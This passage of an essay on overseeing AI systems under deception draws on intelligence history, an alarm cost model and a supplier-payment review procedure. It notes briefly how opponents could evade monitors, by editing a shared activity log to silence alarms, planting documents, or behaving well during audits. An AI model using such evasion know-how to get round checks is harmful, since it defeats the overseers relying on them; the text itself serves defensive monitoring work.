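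These experiments measured bias and the quality of people's probability judgments, but not how well they caught a deceiver. The results are a good reason not to rely on ACH to reach a verdict. An overseer can still list explanations and missing evidence as a reminder of what to check, then estimate the probabilities separately.

Statistical methods may improve those estimates. Karvetski and others had earlier found that judgments became more accurate when researchers made each person's probabilities coherent and then took a weighted average. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone took from the same planted document.

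### When suspicion explains everything

Deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look planned. Heuer warns that once analysts assume it, almost no evidence can change their minds. Anyone convinced that a defector is false can treat mistakes in his story as lies and accurate details as attempts to gain trust. Heuer's example is Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 1964. The CIA suspected he was a Soviet plant and confined him for more than three years, but later accepted him as genuine.

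Evidence supports a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. If a real defector is just as likely as a plant to make mistakes, then mistakes are no reason to suspect that a defector is a plant. An investigator should therefore decide before an interview which answers would count against deception.

Suspicion can also make people miss opportunities. In November 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he would visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was probably cover for preparing an attack. Sadat did visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

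A suspicion does less harm when someone can test it and drop it if it is wrong. In late 1943 Britain asked the United States for help against the V-1, a German flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff wondered whether the weapon was a deception meant to draw effort away from the Normandy landings. They agreed to help if a reviewer they chose could examine all of Britain's evidence. The reviewer, the mathematician H. P. Robertson, accepted the evidence within an hour. Germany began its V-1 attacks on London the following June.

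Jones thought outside review was necessary but should interfere as little as possible. He had spent so much time answering committees' questions about German weapons that Churchill gave him permission to skip their meetings.

### When a deception alarm is worth having

Ben-Zvi, who studied the five surprise attacks mentioned earlier, proposed giving more weight to specific warnings. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi hadn't considered cases where leaders were right to ignore such warnings. Without those cases, nobody can tell how many false alarms the proposal would cause.

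Suppose an opponent manipulates 10 of the 10,000 cases that an AI system handles each day. As in earlier examples, a missed manipulation costs 50 and a review costs 1. The overseer can choose between a moderate alarm, which detects 90% of manipulated cases and goes off on 1% of honest ones, and a sensitive one, which detects 99% and goes off on 5%:

| | Moderate alarm | Sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
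| Manipulated cases detected | 9 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 100 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Losses avoided minus cost of reviews | +341 | −14 |

The moderate alarm is worth having even though more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. The sensitive alarm detects about one more manipulation a day but adds 400 reviews, so the overseer would do slightly better with no alarm than with the sensitive one. At these costs, responding to warnings is worthwhile only if more than 2% of them are real.

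The share of warnings that are real depends on how common manipulation is. Let b be the fraction of cases that an opponent manipulates, d the fraction of those that the alarm detects, and f the fraction of honest cases that set it off. Then

share of alarms that are real = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

If an opponent manipulated only one case in 10,000, about 0.9% of the moderate alarm's warnings would be real, and the alarm would cost more than it saved. If each miss cost 5,000, even the sensitive alarm would be worthwhile. The overseer could therefore use a more sensitive setting for high-stakes cases, which should also be the focus of audits.

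An overseer with two moderate alarms can reduce the number of reviews by checking only cases that set off both. This would detect about eight manipulated cases and raise one false alarm a day, assuming the alarms' errors are independent. But if both alarms read the same activity log, they may raise the same false alarms, and an opponent who can edit the log can silence both.

The overseer seldom knows b in advance. Random checks can give an estimate, but if an opponent manipulates one case in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one manipulated case. Until the overseer has an estimate, it should try several plausible values of b and calculate whether the alarm is worthwhile at each.

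### Military work on trust in AI

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, begins with an example of how AI could help soldiers consider deception. A program flags an unusual arrangement of armoured vehicles. Soldiers suspect it is a feint, or that the vehicles are protecting something valuable such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. This follows Heuer's advice to compare explanations, and it helps most if the enemy can't easily fake all that evidence.

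AI can also make it harder to keep sources separate. According to Pfaff, the XVIII Airborne Corps can now use 20 people for some targeting work that took significantly more people during the Iraq War. In the older process he describes, separate staff sections often examined different kinds of evidence and compared them slowly. If a program combines the sources before anyone sees them, the staff may not know how many support its conclusion.

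The same is true of linking records so that new information in one updates the others. Pfaff notes that computer scientists originally developed such links to expose tampering, since anyone who changed one record would also have to change related ones. But automatic updates could also spread one false report through many assessments.

Pfaff cites Zerilli and others, who argue that an AI system can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. In a shorter article, *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) adds that past accuracy and calibration are least helpful for judging plans and predictions about an enemy's intentions. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning.

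The monograph proposes judging the people and the AI together by how well they understand a situation and adapt to it. Its 13 suggested measures include how clearly the system shows uncertainty and how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and agrees with existing knowledge. But a well-made deception could also explain the evidence and agree with existing knowledge, and none of the 13 directly measures whether sources are independent. An overseer who adopts them should add a measure of source independence.

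Pfaff's views are his own, not Army policy, but he draws on official guidance. The Army's targeting manual divides the work among 26 roles and requires staff to assess the results of a strike before deciding what to do next. An intelligence directive on analytic standards covers how analysts express the likelihood that a judgment is true. He also cites the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on what makes a system trustworthy. These documents help an organisation divide responsibility, state uncertainty and test models, but it still needs its own plan for what to do when an opponent may be manipulating the confidence signal.

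### A review procedure

Suppose a company uses three AI models to check suppliers' requests to change their bank details. For one request, all three report at least 98% confidence that it is genuine. Before relying on that agreement, the overseer should trace each score back to the evidence behind it. All three models read the same email and the same page on the supplier's website. Someone who had broken into the supplier's network could have changed both, so the overseer should count the three scores as one.

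The overseer should record where each channel's evidence originated, which programs handled it and who could have altered it at each step, then group the channels that share a weak point. The overseer should repeat this whenever the company changes a model, search program or data supplier, because the change could give previously separate channels a shared weak point.

At least one check should never use the confidence signal. In this example, an employee could phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. The employee shouldn't see the models' answers or scores. The company should choose cases for these checks at random or by payment size, not by the models' confidence. If an opponent has manipulated 5% of the requests from one source, 59 random checks of that source's requests give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

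Jones warned that telling a source too much about what is already known can bias the source's later reports, but he also found that people he trusted worked better when he explained what he was looking for and why. The employee should therefore know what question to answer and why it matters, but not what the models concluded.

Before the call, the overseer should write down how each outcome would affect the decision. For example, the payment goes ahead if the supplier confirms the new account, stops if the supplier denies it, and waits if nobody answers. The overseer should also note any evidence that ought to exist, such as a change in the secure register. Otherwise, people could interpret an unanswered call to fit what they already believe, either dismissing it as unimportant or treating it as proof of fraud.

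The company should also decide in advance how to respond if it suspects manipulation. Its rules might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A separate check contradicts a high-confidence answer | Hold the case and check others from the same source |
| Several cases from one source fail the check | Stop using the confidence signal for that source |
| Someone finds a planted document | Remove it, find every decision that relied on it, and give those cases to new reviewers and fresh model sessions |
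| The review queue fills up | Hold high-stakes cases and keep the cut-off where it is |
| After repairs, 150 random cases in a row pass the check | Start using the signal for that source again |

The last rule uses the same 150-case standard as the audits of high-stakes cases described earlier, so an opponent can still pass it by not manipulating the signal during the checks.

An opponent could exploit these rules by planting obvious signs of tampering in a good source, so that the company stops trusting it. To limit the damage, the company should suspend only the affected source and set a date by which one named person must confirm or lift the suspension. Jones noted that when too many people watch for the same danger, each may assume that someone else will act.
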